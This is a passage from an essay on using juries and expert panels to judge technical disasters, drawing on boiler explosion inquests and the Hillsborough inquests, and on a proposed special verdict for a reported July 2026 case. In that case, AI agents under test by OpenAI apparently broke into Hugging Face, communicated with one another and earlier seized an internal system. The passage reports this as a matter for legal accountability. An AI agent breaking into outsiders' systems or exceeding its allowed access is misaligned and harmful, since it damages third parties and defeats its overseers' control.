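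On 4 October 2026 the government dropped its wider plans for trials by judge alone but kept the plans for technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) cites the personal and financial burdens that months-long trials place on jurors, not an inability to understand the evidence. JUSTICE, a legal reform charity, strongly opposes the restrictions on jury trial. According to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), the Bill finished its stages in the House of Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December. It has not yet become law.

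The burden on jurors is also a problem for a review jury. Few people can leave work for six months, and a panel of those who can would be less representative. Giving technical questions to experts would shorten the hearing, which is a good reason to do it even for questions that jurors could eventually understand.

### Exploding boilers

A coroner's jury resembles a review jury more closely than any trial jury does. In England, coroners hold inquests into violent or unexplained deaths, sometimes with a jury. An inquest has no plaintiff or defendant. The jurors decide who died and how, but may not declare a named person guilty of a crime or liable to pay compensation.

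In the nineteenth century, these juries often had to explain why a steam boiler had burst. Explosions killed dozens of people in a typical year. The jurors usually heard from local witnesses, who might include the boiler's owner, its maker or an engineer one of them employed. A popular explanation was that the stoker had let the water run low, and the stoker was often dead and couldn't dispute it. Many juries returned verdicts of accidental death. Engineers from the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which inspected boilers for its members, examined wrecks themselves and repeatedly found that the plates had rusted thin or the boiler was badly made.

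The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 gave the investigation of explosions to experts. Owners had to report an explosion to the Board of Trade, a government department, within 24 hours, whether or not anyone had died. The Board could send an engineer to investigate. For a serious case, it could appoint a formal court of at least two commissioners, including a lawyer and an engineer who knew boilers. The commissioners could find someone at fault and order that person to pay the costs of the inquiry. Coroners continued to hold inquests into the deaths.

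This history favours experts on the question of cause. An engineer who measures a boiler plate and finds it worn to the thickness of a coin has better evidence than twelve townspeople listening to the boiler's owner. The jurors may not have reasoned badly, though, since few people would have reached the truth from the witnesses they heard. The Act also had the commissioners decide who was to blame, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reserve that question for jurors. But by 1882 engineers largely agreed on why boilers burst and how often owners should inspect them, so once the commissioners knew the cause, they could usually tell easily whether the owner had been careless. Engineers have no such agreement about AI agents, so an expert who blamed a developer today would rely much more on personal opinion.

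### The Hillsborough inquests

More than a century later, another coroner's jury examined a much larger technical disaster. On 15 April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 96 Liverpool supporters, and a 97th died of his injuries in 2021. Police had opened an exit gate to relieve pressure outside, and the crowd went down a tunnel into two enclosures, or pens, that were already full.

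The first inquest jury returned verdicts of accidental death in 1991. In 2012 an independent panel published documents showing that the police had altered 164 officers' statements, in most cases to remove criticism of the force. The High Court quashed the verdicts that December. New inquests opened on 31 March 2014, and the jurors retired to consider their answers on 6 April 2016.

The coroner, Sir John Goldring, gave the jury 14 general questions. According to the Home Secretary's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 26th April 2016* (2016), they also had to answer two questions about each of the 96 people, which meant 192 further answers. The table shortens the general questions and the jury's replies from Liverpool FC's *Hillsborough inquests how the jury answered the 14 questions*.

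| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the 96 die from crushing after a large number of people entered through exit gates? | Yes |
| 2 | Did errors in police planning contribute to the danger? | Yes |
| 3 | Did police errors on the day contribute to the danger at the turnstiles? | Yes |
| 4, 5 | Did commanding officers' errors contribute to the crush, including when they ordered the gates open? | Yes to both |
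| 6 | Are you sure that those who died were unlawfully killed? | Yes, by a majority |
| 7 | Did supporters' behaviour contribute to the danger at the turnstiles? If not, may it have done? | No to both |
| 8, 9 | Did defects in the stadium, or in its safety certification, contribute to the disaster? | Yes to both |
| 10 | Did the club's errors in managing the stadium or preparing for the match contribute? | Yes |
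| 11 | Did the club's errors on the day contribute? If not, may they have done? | No, but they may have |
| 12 | Should the club's consulting engineers have done more to detect unsafe features? | Yes |
| 13, 14 | Did errors in the police and ambulance response contribute to the loss of lives? | Yes to both |

The jurors could add short explanations. On question 4, they wrote that commanders should have closed the tunnel because the pens were full, and should have done so before anyone asked to open the gate. Their reasons for their answer to question 8 included that the crush barriers did not fully comply with the Green Guide, the official guidance on safety at sports grounds. They also found that the engineers had not made their own calculations when the club hired them, and had later failed to recalculate how many people the ground could hold.

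Nine jurors with no special qualifications answered questions about crowd engineering and gave reasons specific enough for anyone to check against the evidence. They had expert witnesses, a written standard to apply and more than two years to learn, so their success doesn't show that a jury could do the same in a week. In 1991, a different jury had returned a much less critical verdict on the same disaster, partly because the records had been doctored. For a review jury relying on a developer's files, getting honest records may matter more than improving the jurors.

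Question 6 was less well designed because it combined four points into one yes-or-no answer. To say yes, the jurors had to be sure that the police commander, David Duckenfield, owed the supporters a duty of care, that he had broken it, that this had caused the deaths, and that his failure was bad enough to be criminal. They said yes by seven votes to two, according to ITV News' *Hillsborough jury* (2016), but the answer doesn't show which of the four points the other two jurors doubted. In 2019 a criminal jury acquitted Duckenfield of manslaughter. That jury heard different evidence thirty years after the event, so the verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, but the public would have found them easier to reconcile if the inquest had put the four points separately.

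In contrast, the double questions about supporters and the club worked well. With "may have" as an option, the jury could report a real suspicion about the club without claiming to have proved it. The jury declined to say even "may have" about the supporters, which cleared them far more completely than a single "no" would have.

### A special verdict on the Hugging Face break-in

A special verdict is a jury's written answers to separate questions, in place of one general verdict. The draft special verdict below is for a 25-person jury reviewing the break-in at Hugging Face. It assumes that three specialists with no ties to either company have already heard both sides' experts, answered the technical questions, and published any disagreements among themselves.

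| | Question | Who answers | How sure they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did agents that OpenAI was testing break into Hugging Face in July 2026? | Nobody, because the companies agree | |
| 2 | Did impossible tasks, contact between the agents, or the model's training contribute to the attack? | Experts | For each: "did" if more likely than not; otherwise "may have", "did not" or "cannot tell" |
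| 3 | How often would the same model attack in similar conditions? | Experts | A range, or "cannot tell" |
| 4 | Before approving the restart on 7 July, did OpenAI's staff have clear warning that agents might still be able to communicate? | Jurors | More likely than not |
| 5 | How long would a competent team have needed to look for the remaining routes, and how likely was it to find them? | Experts | A range |
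| 6 | Would a careful company with such a warning have waited until it had looked? | Jurors, using answer 5 | Majority opinion |
| 7 | Was OpenAI careless to restart when it did? | Jurors | More likely than not |
| 8 | Would waiting have prevented the break-in? | Both | More likely than not |
| 9 | Did anyone at OpenAI recognise a serious danger to outsiders and go ahead regardless? | Jurors | Clearly proved, with at least 17 votes |

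Question 3 may have no useful answer because OpenAI has locked away the main model. The "cannot tell" option means experts don't have to guess. Question 9 is by far the most damaging to the people concerned, so it has a higher standard of proof. Because jurors seem to treat different standards in much the same way, the draft also requires more votes.

Question 6 has no standard of proof because it asks what a company owes to strangers, which the evidence alone can't settle. The jurors would still need figures from the experts. Learned Hand, who had wanted a board of experts to advise juries, later suggested a way to use such figures. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, he wrote that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was meant to prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the experts say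 a three-day search would have cost $300,000 and cut the chance of a break-in by ten percentage points. The search was worth making if a break-in does more than $3 million of harm. The experts supply the cost and the probability, and the jurors decide whether breaking into a company that stores other people's models and data does that much harm, and whether a company should take more care with strangers' property than with its own.

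Question 8 needs both groups. Experts can estimate whether a search would have found the routes. Jurors can judge whether OpenAI's staff would have searched while they waited, which depends on what the staff were like and what their managers wanted. Suppose the experts put the chance that a search would have worked at 60 percent, and the jurors put the chance that staff would have searched at 80 percent. Then there is only a 48 percent chance that waiting would have prevented the break-in, so the answer is no, even though each step was more likely than not. Jurors who considered the steps one at a time would probably answer yes, so whoever presides should show them the multiplication.

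Votes on separate questions can also conflict. Suppose eight jurors answer yes to both questions 4 and 6, nine answer yes only to question 4, and eight answer yes only to question 6. The jury then finds by 17 to 8 that OpenAI had a clear warning, and by 16 to 9 that a careful company with such a warning would have waited. Together these findings seem to imply that OpenAI was careless, but only eight of the 25 jurors think so. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Some philosophers would accept the implied conclusion because the jury's published reasons would then support its finding, but this would condemn a company that 17 jurors thought should be cleared. Under the draft, jurors therefore vote separately on question 7, and that vote decides. The jury should publish all three counts so that readers can see what happened.

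The experts should answer first, but that could let them decide the case in effect, as Burke thought the judges had done in Hastings's trial. Two rules would limit their influence. First, experts should give conditional answers where the answer depends on what people knew. For example, they might answer question 5 by estimating two days if the staff had the records of 26 June, when agents gained control of an internal system, and three weeks if they didn't. The jurors would then decide whether the staff had the records. Second, the jurors should be free to reject an expert's answer if they give a written reason beyond disliking it, such as a tie the expert hid or a fact the expert got wrong.

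Some of the evidence on questions 4 and 5 would be secret, either because it could help an attacker or because it would help OpenAI's competitors. Whoever presides, and not OpenAI, should decide what stays secret, using rules like these:

- Both sides' experts and the three specialists see the original material and promise to keep it confidential. Neither side may rely on anything that the other side's experts have not seen.
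- The jurors read a summary that leaves out dangerous details. American courts already do something similar under a 1980 law on classified information, which lets judges replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.
- If the experts can't agree that the summary is fair, the jurors read the disputed passage in a closed room, without phones or copies.
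- The published verdict identifies every answer that depended on secret material.

A summary will usually be enough for question 5, where the jurors need only a length of time and a probability. A summary is riskier for question 4. If an engineer wrote on 6 July that the agents "might find another way in, but we've looked", a summary could make the message sound like a warning or like reassurance, so jurors deciding what the staff understood would need to read the message itself.
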